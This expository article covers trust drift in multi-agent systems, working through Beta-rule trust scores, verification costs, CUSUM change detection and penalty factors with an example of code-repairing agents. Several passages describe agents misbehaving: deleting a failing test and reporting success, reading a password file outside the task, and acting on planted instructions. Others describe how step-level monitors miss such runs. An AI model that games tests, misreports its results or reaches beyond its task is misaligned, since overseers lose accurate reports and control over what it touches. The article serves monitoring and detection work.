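# Trust drift in multi-agent systems: how small deviations and consistent behaviour change trust between agents

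## What trust between agents is and how it is measured

A multi-agent system is a group of software programs, or agents, that divide a task among themselves and pass work to one another. Trust is one agent's expectation that another will do its part properly. Agents revise that expectation as they watch each other work. Over a long collaboration, many small revisions can add up to a large and lasting change, called trust drift.

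Many agents today are language models, programs that produce text and can also operate other software. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical team of code-repairing agents, which has to fix a login bug in a private repository. A patching agent may edit files in the authentication folder, a debugging agent may run the tests, and a cleanup agent may only remove temporary files. Suppose the cleanup agent reports that it has finished. The debugging agent can accept the report and carry on, or it can first check the list of deleted files, which takes time and computation. The check is wasted effort if the cleanup was sound. But if the cleanup agent deleted a failing test, skipping the check means the team ships a broken login and no longer has the test that would have exposed the fault.

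Call the debugging agent the observer, since it holds the trust, and the cleanup agent the partner. (Much of the literature has "trustor" and "trustee" for these roles.)

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and reputation

*Addressing Concept Drift in Reputation Assessment* (Player and Griffiths) defines trust as one agent's expectation that another will perform a task. The first agent usually calculates this expectation from its past experience with the second. A trust score expresses the expectation on a scale from 0 to 1.

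A partner's trustworthiness is the rate at which it actually behaves well. In Player and Griffiths's simulations, every agent has such a rate. An agent with a rate of 0.7 behaves well in seven out of ten interactions on average, but observers see only the outcomes. Outside a simulation, nobody can look up the rate. A score of 0.95 for the cleanup agent therefore describes the debugging agent's records, which become a poor guide once the cleanup agent's behaviour changes.

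An observer relies on a partner when it uses the partner's work without checking it. The alternative is verification, which means spending resources to check the work first. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, puts the assessment of an entity's reliability before the decision to depend on it. The decision does not always follow the assessment. An observer may think highly of a partner and still check its work because a mistake would be ruinous. It may also rely on a partner it thinks poorly of if checking would be a greater burden than any mistake could be. Trust is calibrated when it matches the partner's real reliability and leads to the right amount of checking.

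An agent's expectations are hard to observe directly, but its checks are easy to count. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that trust between AI agents has no standard measure. It adapts an idea from experimental economics, inferring trust from how much of a limited budget an agent spends on verifying a teammate, with low spending indicating trust. This is a better measure than asking a language model how much it trusts a teammate, because its answer may not match how much it checks. The measure works cleanly only if the experimenter holds fixed the stakes and the amount of budget each check uses, because both also affect how much checking is worthwhile.

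Reputation is trust that an observer forms from other agents' reports as well as from direct experience. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe the basic scheme, in which parties rate each other after a transaction and the system combines the ratings into a score that helps others decide whether to deal with the same party later. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) hold that a partner has no objective reputation, only a subjective one according to whoever supplied the ratings.

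Reputation can differ greatly from trustworthiness. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by rating each other favourably and making honest sales beforehand, and the sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious at the last moment. Ordinary users also distort ratings. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites a finding by Resnick and colleagues that eBay ratings are almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings correlate strongly, which suggests that people return favours and retaliate.

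Another weakness is that a reputation attaches to a name. Jøsang and Ismail point out that a dishonest participant can shed a bad record by taking a new name. With language-model agents, the model behind a name can also change, so that a new and possibly worse model inherits a good record. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that such a change should expire the old evidence and require new validation.

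### Trust drift, behavioural drift and constraint drift

"Trust drift" has no settled meaning. NHIMG, an industry site on the identities of software agents, warns that trust drift "becomes invisible between reviews" when agents cache decisions over long sessions, but does not define the term. In *The Dynamics of Trust* (2026), a mathematical model of how trust changes, the drift rate is the steady trend up or down, separate from random fluctuation and sudden shocks. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracks how chat models' scores on tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety change from one release to the next, which does not involve one agent's trust in another.

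For agents that work together, trust drift can usefully be defined as a lasting change in trust that builds up from many small updates, whether or not the partner's reliability has changed. The definition covers both cases because the observer cannot tell them apart from the trust score alone. The debugging agent's falling trust is correct if the cleanup agent is getting worse, but if the cleanup agent has not changed, the fall may come from a run of bad luck, false reports or a badly chosen update rule.

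Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what an agent does, whether or not anyone's trust in it changes. *Agent Drift* (2026) studies it in teams of language models whose behaviour degrades over long interactions.

Li and colleagues define constraint drift as a safety constraint's loss of operational force as agents hand work along. They say a constraint has force if it is available when an agent acts and is attached to the authority under which the agent acts. Someone must also be able to check it against the action's effect and reconstruct the decision afterwards. Constraints in language-model teams are instructions written as sentences, which agents summarise and reword. Li and colleagues give an example in which a rule against deleting files outside the authentication folder turns into "clean up irrelevant files".

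That is memory drift, one of five overlapping forms of drift in their account. In authority drift, permission to read becomes permission to edit. In information-flow drift, secrets cross a channel they should not, as when an access key ends up in an internal message. In accountability drift, the system logs an action, but nobody can show afterwards that anyone authorised it. In utility-induced drift, an agent weakens a rule to make the task look successful, for instance by deleting a failing test and then reporting success.

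Each agent can appear compliant while this happens. The cleanup agent may carry out its garbled instruction perfectly, and the debugging agent's trust in it may stay at 0.95. Constraint drift can thus make a team unsafe without any trust drift, and it will not show up in a trust score that measures only whether partners follow the instructions they received.

### From Marsh's formula to the Beta rule

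Attempts to have programs calculate trust go back to Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (University of Stirling, 1994). Until then, designers of multi-agent systems had mostly assumed that agents were trustworthy. Marsh quotes one of them, Rosenschein, who in 1985 called this assumption "absolutely essential" to his model. The assumption held in a laboratory where every agent came from the same designer, but Marsh argued that it would fail elsewhere.

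His agents hold trust as a number from −1, complete distrust, up to but excluding +1. He left out +1 because it would mean blind trust, and an agent that trusts blindly no longer considers its partner at all. To decide whether to cooperate, an agent first calculates its trust in the partner for the situation at hand:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust in the partner

It then compares the result with a cooperation threshold:

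threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

The trust required thus rises with the risk of the job and falls with the partner's competence. Marsh documented that the formulas break down in some edge cases. Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, an agent facing the worst possible utility with a partner it completely distrusts can compute a high situational trust. The threshold also becomes infinite when competence and distrust cancel out. The general design, in which a score summarises the past and a threshold turns that score into a decision, has lasted better than the formulas.

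Jøsang and Ismail gave the score a statistical footing eight years later. They were designing for online markets, and they described most of the existing reputation systems as intuitive and ad hoc. Their method is to count. If the observer has seen r successes and s failures, then

trust = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

The reasoning behind the formula runs as follows. Before it has any evidence, the observer treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each outcome makes some rates more plausible and others less, and after r successes and s failures the plausibilities form a curve that statisticians call a Beta distribution. The formula gives the mean of that curve. In practice the observer starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure, adds each real outcome to the tally, and divides the successes by the total. In Jøsang and Ismail's own example, seven good outcomes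 and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.8. (They call this the most likely value. It is the average, and the curve peaks a little higher, at 7/8.)

The debugging agent starts with a trust of 1/2 in a cleanup agent it has never met. Twenty successful jobs raise this to 21/22 = 0.955. One failure then lowers it to 21/23 = 0.913.

A single trust score cannot distinguish an unknown agent from one with a mixed record, because a stranger and a partner with fifty successes and fifty failures both score 0.5. Player and Griffiths separate the two cases by writing the score as a sum of two parts. After r successes and s failures, the first part is r ÷ (r + s + 2), which comes from the evidence. The second is a starting guess, normally 0.5, multiplied by an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (r + s + 2). The uncertainty is 1 for a stranger, whose score is therefore just the starting guess, and the uncertainty falls to 0.09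 after twenty successes. Player and Griffiths also let the observer replace the 0.5 with a guess based on what it has learnt about other agents with similar visible features, so a new cleanup agent that resembles a proven one could start higher.

Jøsang and Ismail accept fractional outcomes, so a half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each side of the tally, and they let important transactions carry more weight than trivial ones. Much of the Beta rule's appeal is its simplicity. The textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* criticises trust models as having become indecipherable to anyone without a doctorate in mathematics, but the Beta rule needs only two counters and a division. *DynaTrust* (2026) still uses the Beta distribution to score language-model agents, with heavier penalties for bad behaviour.

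Under this rule, trust can drift even when nothing about the partner changes. A cleanup agent with a constant 10% chance of failing each job has about a 12% chance of starting with twenty straight successes, which would bring its score to 0.955. If it then fails 18 of the next 180 jobs, its usual rate, the score falls to 183/202 = 0.906, correcting the early overestimate.

### When to check

A score of 0.913 does not yet tell the debugging agent what to do. It also needs to know how much an undetected failure would cost and how much a check costs. If it relies on the cleanup agent, its expected loss is the chance of failure times the size of the loss. If it checks, it pays for the check whatever happens and, on the simplest assumption, catches any fault in time. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

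(1 − trust) × loss > cost of checking

If a deleted test would create 12 units of work for the team and a check takes 1, then checking and not checking involve the same expected work at a trust score of 1 − 1/12, or about 0.917.

| Record so far | Trust score | Expected loss without a check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.500 | 6.00 | Check |
| 10 successes | 0.917 | 1.00 | No difference |
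| 20 successes | 0.955 | 0.55 | Rely |
| 20 successes, 1 failure | 0.913 | 1.04 | Check |
| 21 successes, 1 failure | 0.917 | 1.00 | No difference |
| 22 successes, 1 failure | 0.920 | 0.96 | Rely |
| 20 successes, 2 failures | 0.875 | 1.50 | Check |

After twenty jobs without a failure, the debugging agent does best to rely on its partner without checking. One failure lowers the trust score by only 0.04, but it raises the expected loss of relying on the partner from 0.55 to 1.04. This is just above the loss from checking, so checking becomes the better choice.

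A drop of 0.04 in trust nearly doubles the estimated chance of failure, from 1/22 to 2/23. The drop looks small because the score measures success, whereas the decision depends on the chance of failure. The first failure after any clean record has about this effect, unless the record is very short. After 200 successes, a single failure lowers trust only from 0.995 to 0.990, but the expected loss still almost doubles.

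The doubling changes what the observer does only if it raises the expected loss above the cost of a check. With twenty successes on record, the first failure flips the decision if the potential loss is between 11.5 and 22 times that cost. If the potential loss is 3 times the cost of a check, the expected loss rises from 0.14 to 0.26 times that cost, and the debugging agent relies on its partner both before and after the failure. If the potential loss is 100 times the cost, the expected loss rises from 4.5 to 8.7 times, and the agent checks both before and after. Marsh noticed the same sensitivity in his own formalism, where small differences in the inputs could produce large differences in the result. He thought this might be sensible for inputs as basic as the perceived risk.

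The threshold also determines how many successes offset a failure. At a loss of 12 and a cost of 1, a partner with no failures reaches break-even after ten successes, and each failure adds eleven to that number. A partner with one failure therefore needs 21 successes, which leaves the cleanup agent in the table one success short. A second failure would leave it twelve short.

Two simplifications in the rule are questionable. First, it assumes that a check catches every fault. If the debugging agent's check catches only 80% of faults, it saves 0.8 × 1.04 = 0.83 after the failure, which is less than it costs, so the decision does not flip. Second, the rule treats a check only as protection, although the observer often needs the check to learn the outcome. The scheme in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* updates an agent's reputation only on outcomes that a later check, a challenge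 or a contradiction has corroborated. An observer that stops checking at 0.955 loses many of these corroborated outcomes. If it records each unchecked job as a success, its trust will keep rising without any new evidence about the partner.

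## When a small deviation is evidence of a change

The Beta rule assumes that a partner has one fixed success rate, so it gives a first failure after twenty good jobs the same weight as any other result. But the debugging agent also needs to know whether the cleanup agent made a mistake that any sound agent makes occasionally or has become worse.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a sound cleanup agent errs on 2% of its jobs and a degraded one on 10%. A degraded agent is then five times as likely to err on a job as a sound one. This ratio, 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5, is the likelihood ratio of an error. The odds of degradation are the chance that the agent is degraded divided by the chance that it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies these odds by 5 after each error.

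If the debugging agent initially gives degradation a 1% chance, the odds of degradation are 1 to 99. Consecutive errors change those odds as follows.

| Errors in a row | Odds of degradation | Chance of degradation | Chance that the next job fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% | 8.9% |

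After one error, the cleanup agent is still almost certainly sound. With the same costs as before, checking is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds 8.3%, which here takes four errors in a row. The observer that used the Beta rule started checking after a single failure. It had only 21 jobs from which to estimate the error rate, whereas this observer treats the 2% and 10% error rates as known. If those rates are wrong, waiting for four errors is not justified.

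The initial probability of degradation matters too. If the debugging agent has just learnt that the cleanup agent runs on a new model, it might put that probability at 10%, and a single error would then raise it to 36%.

Each success is weak evidence that the agent has not degraded. A degraded agent succeeds 90% of the time and a sound one 98%, so each success multiplies the odds of degradation by 0.90 ÷ 0.98 = 0.918, and about 19 successes offset one error. An unbiased observer therefore weighs a failure far more heavily than a success, even if the designer adds no penalty factor. The imbalance is this large because errors are rare. If sound agents failed 20% of the time and degraded ones 40%, two or three successes would offset a failure.

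Multiplying by 5 each time is correct only if the errors are independent. If a broken file server caused all three failures, a sound agent would have failed too, so together they provide almost no evidence about the cleanup agent.

The observer also needs a way to estimate the 2%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that agents' success rates vary a good deal between repeated trials of the same task. It recommends running the task many times, with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory held constant, to find the normal range before calling a deviation drift.

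### Deviations that are not plain errors

Many deviations are not errors, and the ratio of 5 does not apply to them. For each kind of deviation, the observer has to estimate how much more often a changed agent would show it than an unchanged agent would.

Suppose the cleanup agent has always reported in sentences, and one day it returns an accurate report as a table. This departs from its past behaviour but breaks no rule. If the old model used a table once in 1,000 jobs and a new model does so half the time, the likelihood ratio for a change of model is 500. The ratio for a loss of reliability may be close to 1, since the new model could be better or worse than the old one. The debugging agent should therefore give the old record less weight and check the next few jobs, but it should not record a failure.

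A harmless action outside the agent's task is harder to judge. Suppose the cleanup agent reads a file of passwords, changes nothing and finishes its job. The outcome is a success. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, argue that monitors miss such runs, in which every step looks plausible and the final product may be correct, but the agent has strayed from the task the user authorised. They distinguish departures from the agent's role, from its goal and from the evidence it may rely on.

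He and colleagues tested nine measures that score one step at a time, on attacks that used only legitimate tools. The best reached 73.49% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% separates good runs from bad perfectly. When a language model instead scored each run's role, goal and evidence against the original task, the figure rose to 97–99%. Those scores came from finished runs, so an observer that has to decide midway has less evidence. Their live monitor carries small deviations forward from step to step, and it had more trouble with agents that appeared to make progress while leaving parts of the task undone.

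An unexpected step can also be a legitimate way of doing the job. The cleanup agent may read a file outside its folder to check that nothing depends on the file it is about to delete. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines an agent as having drifted only if its run no longer matches any acceptable way of doing the task. According to the same paper, a drifted agent may return to on-task steps for a while, so a few normal jobs after a suspicious one do not rule out drift.

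Lack of skill and bad intent can produce the same act. (For a program, "intent" can simply mean that the deviation serves some other aim, such as an instruction planted by an attacker.) If the cleanup agent deletes a test, the observer can check which one it deleted. Suppose that 5 of the repository's 100 tests are failing. An agent that deletes a test by accident will hit a failing one 5% of the time, while an agent that deletes tests to make the results look good will do so almost every time. Deleting a failing test therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of bad intent, which is much stronger evidence than an ordinary error provides.

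The harm a deviation causes is separate from how strongly it suggests that the partner has changed. A mistake in a file path can permanently delete a folder, but sound agents may make such mistakes nearly as often as degraded ones. The mistake is therefore weak evidence of a change, although the potential loss is large enough to justify checking the partner's deletions. A one-cent rounding error does little harm, but if every such error favours the same account, the pattern is a reason to trust the partner less.

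### Adding up small deviations

The odds calculation assumes that the cleanup agent has been either sound or degraded from the start, but an agent can be sound for 200 jobs and degrade on the next one. This flaw shows only in long collaborations, where 200 successes push the calculated odds of degradation so low that it would take eleven errors in a row just to bring them back to the original 1%.

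Sequential tests reassess the evidence after every outcome. The best known one for detecting changes is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets it fall below zero. With the rates above, the debugging agent adds 19 points for each error, subtracts 1 for each success, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. On average, a sound partner's total falls by 0.6 points per job, so it keeps returning to zero, while a degraded partner's total rises by 1 point per job. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that without the floor at zero, a total that was negative when the change happened would first have to climb back to zero.

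The threshold sets a trade-off between the average run length to false alarm, which is how long a stream with no real change runs before it sets off the alarm by chance, and the expected detection delay, which is the time from a real change to the alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses these standard terms in applying the method to find where a language model's text becomes unfaithful. For the cleanup agent, the averages are as follows, counting from a total of zero.

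| Alarm threshold | Jobs to a false alarm (2% errors) | Jobs to detection (10% errors) | Jobs to detection (4% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 330 | 25 | 100 |
| 50 points | 2,100 | 45 | 290 |

With a threshold of 30 points, two errors trigger an alarm if no more than eight successes separate them. At 50 points, it takes at least three errors. An observer with six sound partners, each doing 50 jobs a day, would have about one false alarm a day at the lower threshold and one a week at the higher. The higher threshold is usually better, since it makes false alarms six times rarer and less than doubles the delay. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies CUSUM to networks of agents, also states that the delay grows at most linearly with the threshold, and it continually adjusts the threshold to hold false alarms at a chosen rate.

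The last column covers a change milder than the test assumes. At an error rate of 4%, the partner makes errors twice as often as before, but its total still falls by an average of 0.2 points per job, so the alarm goes off only after a chance cluster of errors. *Many Steps into One* (2026) derives a power law for the delay in such cases, correcting an earlier proof that the delay was infinite.

Language models give these tests little to work with. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied dialogues of 100 turns in which a model had to keep track of something like a budget or a warehouse's stock. To find out what the detectors could catch, he simulated models that started with an accuracy of 80% and then became worse. When the detectors watched a single dialogue, they caught 80% of the changes within 33 turns only if accuracy had dropped by about 50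 percentage points. Pooling six dialogues brought the detectable drop down to 20 points, and pooling 18 brought it down to 10. (The cleanup agent's fall from 98% to 90% is easier to catch, because errors stand out more against a nearly clean record.)

*Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) combines the Beta rule with the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM. The test adds up how far a partner's outcomes fall below the partner's average so far, less a small tolerance, and the observer drops the partner once the total passes a threshold. In the paper's simulations, one observer chose among ten partners, some of whose success rates fell from 70–90% to 10–30%. When the two best partners' success rates fell, 28.6% of interactions failed with the test and 31.5% without it. When most partners turned bad and later recovered,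 the method did worse than discounting old evidence, because the observer did not return to partners it had dropped.

These are very large changes. With the same settings, a partner whose success rate fell from 98% to 90% would exceed the tolerance by only 0.03 per interaction, and the total would need 400 interactions or more to reach the threshold. Even this estimate is low, because the average includes the recent outcomes and so falls along with the partner's success rate.

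### Fixed and moving baselines

An observer that compares a partner only with its recent behaviour has this problem in a worse form. Suppose that the cleanup agent's error rate rises by one percentage point every 100 jobs, from 2% to 10%. If the debugging agent compares each block of 100 jobs with the one before, it can expect only one extra error each time, such as six instead of five. Chance alone often produces bigger differences. After 800 jobs the cleanup agent errs five times as often as it did at the start, but no single comparison has given much cause for alarm. Comparing the latest block with a fixed reference of 2% would reveal the change, because the block has about ten errors and an agent with a 2% error rate would make that many in fewer than one block in 10,000.

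Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that slowly shifted from mostly safe tools to mostly borderline ones. No single action broke a rule, so the rule checks flagged nothing. A detector that compared the agent with its own rolling history gave a score that peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 by step 300 as the new behaviour became part of that history. A second score, measured against a reference frozen at the start, kept rising.

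The experiment is weaker evidence for frozen references than it first appears. The frozen score took about 200 steps from the start of the drift to cross its alarm level of 0.20, and it had reached only 0.217 by the end. In two of the three scenarios, the rolling score was still higher than the frozen score at step 300, although the two scores are not on the same scale. The frozen score was much higher only when the agent delegated work down longer and longer chains, which the rolling detector did not measure. Fernandez also ran tests in real agent software, but in those tests a script, rather than a language model, chose the tools.

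A fixed reference, however, goes out of date. If the team moves to a new repository, for example, the cleanup agent should behave differently. *MCPShield* (2026), a security layer for agents that call outside tools, compares a baseline window with a recent one but does not treat change alone as malicious, because a tool provider may have good reasons to add a tool or contact a new address.

The observer should therefore keep both baselines. The moving baseline catches sudden changes and adjusts to new work. If the partner's behaviour looks normal against the moving baseline but far from the fixed one, either the partner has drifted slowly or somebody has changed its job. The observer should find out which before updating the fixed baseline, because updating it automatically would make it a second moving baseline.

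The reference period also has to be sound. In Şenol's dialogues, accuracy was about 60% over the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never became harder. A detector that treats the first 30 turns as normal includes most of this drop in its reference period.

### The agent drift index

*Agent Drift* proposes a broader measure with a fixed baseline and distinguishes three types of drift. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from the original intent, as when a financial analysis agent gradually writes less about risks and more about opportunities. In coordination drift, the agents work together less well, for example because a routing agent starts to favour some agents and overloads them. The paper uses "behavioural drift" only for new strategies, as when a compliance agent begins to store intermediate results in the chat history instead of the memory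 tool.

Its Agent Stability Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines twelve measures. Response consistency makes up 30%, and tool use and coordination make up 25% each. A group that covers output length, new kinds of error and human intervention makes up the remaining 20%. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then covers rolling windows of 50 interactions, and the alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

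Twenty interactions are too few to set a baseline for reliability, since even an agent that errs on 10% of jobs will sometimes complete all twenty without an error. Averaging twelve measures can also hide a serious fault. If humans had to override an agent every time and the other eleven measures were perfect, the index would still be 0.93.

A more basic difficulty is that most of the measures track stability rather than correctness. In Şenol's dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on a wrong account of the task and kept reasoning from it in much the same words. An observer that based its trust on consistency would have trusted the model more as its accuracy fell. Şenol did not test the strongest models, which may keep track of such tasks for longer.

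In the 847 simulated workflows in *Agent Drift*, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures follow from how the author set up the simulation and do not show how often real agents drift. Confusingly, the limitations section refers to data from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months. Coordination held steady for about 200 interactions and then dropped sharply. The paper attributes this drop to eroding trust between the agents but reports no measurement of trust.

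### When the whole group shifts

Comparing an agent with its peers can make up for a poor baseline. If five other cleanup agents err on 2% of similar jobs and this one errs on 10%, harder jobs are not the explanation, because they would have affected all six. But the comparison hides any change that affects all six. If they all run on the same model and an update raises every error rate to 10%, each agent looks normal beside the others. This is a realistic worry because language models' errors are correlated, as *Many Steps into One* notes.

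The same similarity is useful when the observer compares the group with its own past. *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour* (Player and Griffiths, 2020) presents RaPTaR, a method that assumes members of a group behave alike at any given time. The observer pools the group's outcomes in one window and tests whether the older and newer parts could have come from the same distribution. If they differ, it deletes the older part. It also records how long each pattern of behaviour lasted and what followed it, to anticipate changes that recur.

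In their simulations, RaPTaR adapted faster than a method that forgets old evidence at a constant rate when the best group to work with changed. Parhizkar and colleagues later found that a simpler method of their own matched or beat RaPTaR in every setting, but they gave each of the ten partners its own success rate, so RaPTaR had little group behaviour to use.

Pooling helps only when the agents change together. If the error rate of all six cleanup agents rises from 2% to 10%, the observer can expect 30 errors in the next 300 jobs instead of 6. If only one agent's rate rises, the pooled rate reaches just 3.3%, and comparing each agent with its peers is the better way to find the change.

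A group can also drift in how its members use words. Suppose the code-repairing team begins with a clear list of temporary files, comes to call them "irrelevant files", and after some weeks applies that phrase to anything that nobody has edited for a month. As with constraint drift, no trust score falls, because each agent still does what the others expect. The stability index in *Agent Drift* rises when agents agree, so it would rate this team as well coordinated. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include communication that drifts until humans can't understand it among the failures they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

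The observer needs a reference from outside the group to detect this kind of drift. Şenol suggests putting the same question to a model that has not seen the conversation, though he has not tested whether differences between the answers give early warning. For the code-repairing team, the fresh model would need the original list of temporary files, because a summary from any current member would pass on the new meaning of "irrelevant files".

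## How trust falls and how it recovers

After the debugging agent decides that the cleanup agent failed a job, it needs a rule for how much to lower its trust and how quickly to restore it. The plain Beta rule gives failures and successes equal weight, but a trusted partner still loses trust much faster than it gains it. Many designs increase this difference by counting each failure several times.

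### Why one failure takes 21 successes to repair

After 20 successes, the cleanup agent's trust score is 21/22 = 0.955. Another success would raise it by 0.002, while a failure would lower it by 0.04, about 21 times as much. After that failure, the agent would need 21 more successes to return to 0.955 (42/44).

Under the plain Beta rule, trust is hard to repair only where it was high to begin with, because each outcome moves the score the same fraction of the way towards 1 or towards 0. At 0.955, a failure lowers the score 21 times as much as a success raises it. At 0.5 the two effects are equal, and at 0.2 a success raises the score four times as much as a failure lowers it.

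A penalty factor, Ψ, makes each failure count as Ψ failures. After r successes and s failures,

trust = (r + 1) ÷ (r + 2 + Ψ × s)

With a penalty factor Ψ of 10, one failure after 20 successes lowers the score to 21/32 = 0.656, and returning it to its previous value takes 210 more successes. In general, a failure after n successes takes Ψ × (n + 1) further successes to repair. The last column of the table shows the number of successes after which the debugging agent can stop checking, if an undetected failure still leads to 12 units of work and a check takes 1.

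| Penalty factor | Score after the failure | Successes to return to 0.955 | Successes until relying costs no more than checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 21 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.840 | 63 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.778 | 105 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.656 | 210 | 100 |

With a penalty factor of 10, a failure that could have cost the team 12 units leads to about 100 units of checking.

### What a penalty does to an honest agent

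Honest agents fail too. Suppose an agent has an error rate of e. Over N jobs it succeeds (1 − e) × N times and fails e × N times, and each failure counts Ψ times. Over a long record the two imagined starting outcomes hardly matter and N cancels out, which leaves

long-run trust = (1 − e) ÷ (1 − e + Ψe)

| Error rate | Ψ = 1 | Ψ = 5 | Ψ = 10 | Ψ = 21 | Ψ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.825 | 0.664 |
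| 2% | 0.980 | 0.907 | 0.831 | 0.700 | 0.495 |
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.792 | 0.655 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.643 | 0.474 | 0.300 | 0.153 |

Without a penalty, the score settles at the agent's real success rate. With one, it settles lower and no longer estimates the chance of success, so it misleads an observer that uses it to decide whether to check. At a penalty factor of 10, a cleanup agent that succeeds 98% of the time settles at 0.831. The debugging agent then expects an unchecked job to lose 2 units and checks every time. The true expected loss is 0.24 units, about a quarter of what each check uses.

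Some systems also isolate an agent from the others when its score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, an agent with a 10% error rate ends up below it when the penalty factor is above 21. With a 5% error rate, this happens when the factor is above 44, and with a 2% error rate, above 114.

New agents are at risk even at error rates well below those limits, because a single failure weighs more in a short record. At a penalty factor of 10, a new agent drops below 0.3 if its first failure comes before its fourth success. An agent with a 10% error rate would have a long-run score of 0.474, well above the threshold, but it has a 34% chance of dropping below the threshold early by failing at least one of its first four jobs.

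Over a long record, changing the threshold can do almost everything a penalty factor does. For example, a penalty factor of 10 with a threshold of 0.3 excludes agents with error rates above 19%. A threshold of 0.81 with no penalty excludes the same agents without distorting the score as an estimate of reliability.

### Reasons for an added penalty

Designers often appeal to human psychology. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, model organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time. They cite Slovic's finding that violations affect trust more than equivalent good behaviour does, and they assume trust erodes about three times as fast as it builds. Baumeister and colleagues argued more broadly in a 2001 review that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones.

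This evidence is about how people react, and a software observer need not react the same way. People may also be responding sensibly to what they observe. An observer that gives good and bad outcomes equal weight still loses trust in a good partner faster than it gained it, and the likelihood ratio for rare errors has the same effect. Pant and Yu's claim that standard Bayesian models give positive and negative evidence equal and opposite effects holds for the tallies in the Beta rule, but it holds for the trust score only at 0.5. To justify a penalty by appeal to human reactions, a designer would have to show that people react even more strongly than equal weighting implies, and that this stronger reaction is justified.

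On eBay, people respond strongly to a seller's first negative rating and much less to later ones. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed sellers' feedback histories and found that the first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a weekly decline of 8%. An earlier version (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2006) gave growth of 7% and a decline of 7%.

The plain Beta rule produces a similar pattern. After 20 successes, the first failure multiplies the estimated chance of failure by 1.9, the second by 1.4 and the third by 1.3. The eBay figures therefore do not show whether buyers add a penalty. Sales are also an imperfect measure of trust, since a buyer who can choose among many similar sellers may switch after a tiny loss of trust.

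Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, the documentation for a product that controls what software agents may do, justifies its penalty differently, by arguing that one serious violation can do more harm than fifty successful actions prevent. But the observer already considers the size of the possible loss when deciding whether to check. If the trust score includes it too, the observer counts the same harm twice, which is how the debugging agent came to check every job of a partner with a 98% success rate. The argument is stronger when a system compares one score with one fixed threshold for every kind of job, because only the score can then account for harm. Even then, a separate threshold for dangerous jobs would account for it more accurately.

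Deterrence is the best of the three arguments. According to *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, an agent stops overstating its abilities once the burden of keeping up the pretence, through tests and repeated dealings, exceeds the gain. Suppose the cleanup agent profits from unchecked work because it can take shortcuts. If it is caught once after 20 good jobs, it loses the freedom to work unchecked for one job when there is no penalty, and for 100 jobs when the penalty factor is 10.

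Deterrence works only on a partner that can avoid the failure and wants future work. A cleanup agent that errs by chance on 2% of jobs cannot err less in response to the threat, and it would make two more errors on average during those 100 jobs. An attacker that needs only one unchecked job has no reason to protect its score afterwards. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers received negative ratings at a higher rate just before they left than over their lifetime on the site. Some may have exploited their reputation before leaving, while others may have left because of the ratings.

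Harsh penalties may weaken the incentive to behave well if a partner that has lost its clean record has little left to protect. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that after a seller's first negative rating, further ones arrived 25% faster. This could equally be because sellers stopped trying or because buyers complain more readily about a seller when someone else already has.

A penalty is therefore easiest to defend for failures that a partner probably chose, such as deleting a failing test and reporting success. The observer does better to count each ordinary error once and set its threshold according to the stakes.

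### Fixed steps

Nomotic keeps a running trust score instead of dividing successes by a total. By default, each agent starts at 0.5, gains 0.01 for a successful action and loses 0.05 for a violation. According to the documentation, this makes trust harder to build than to lose.

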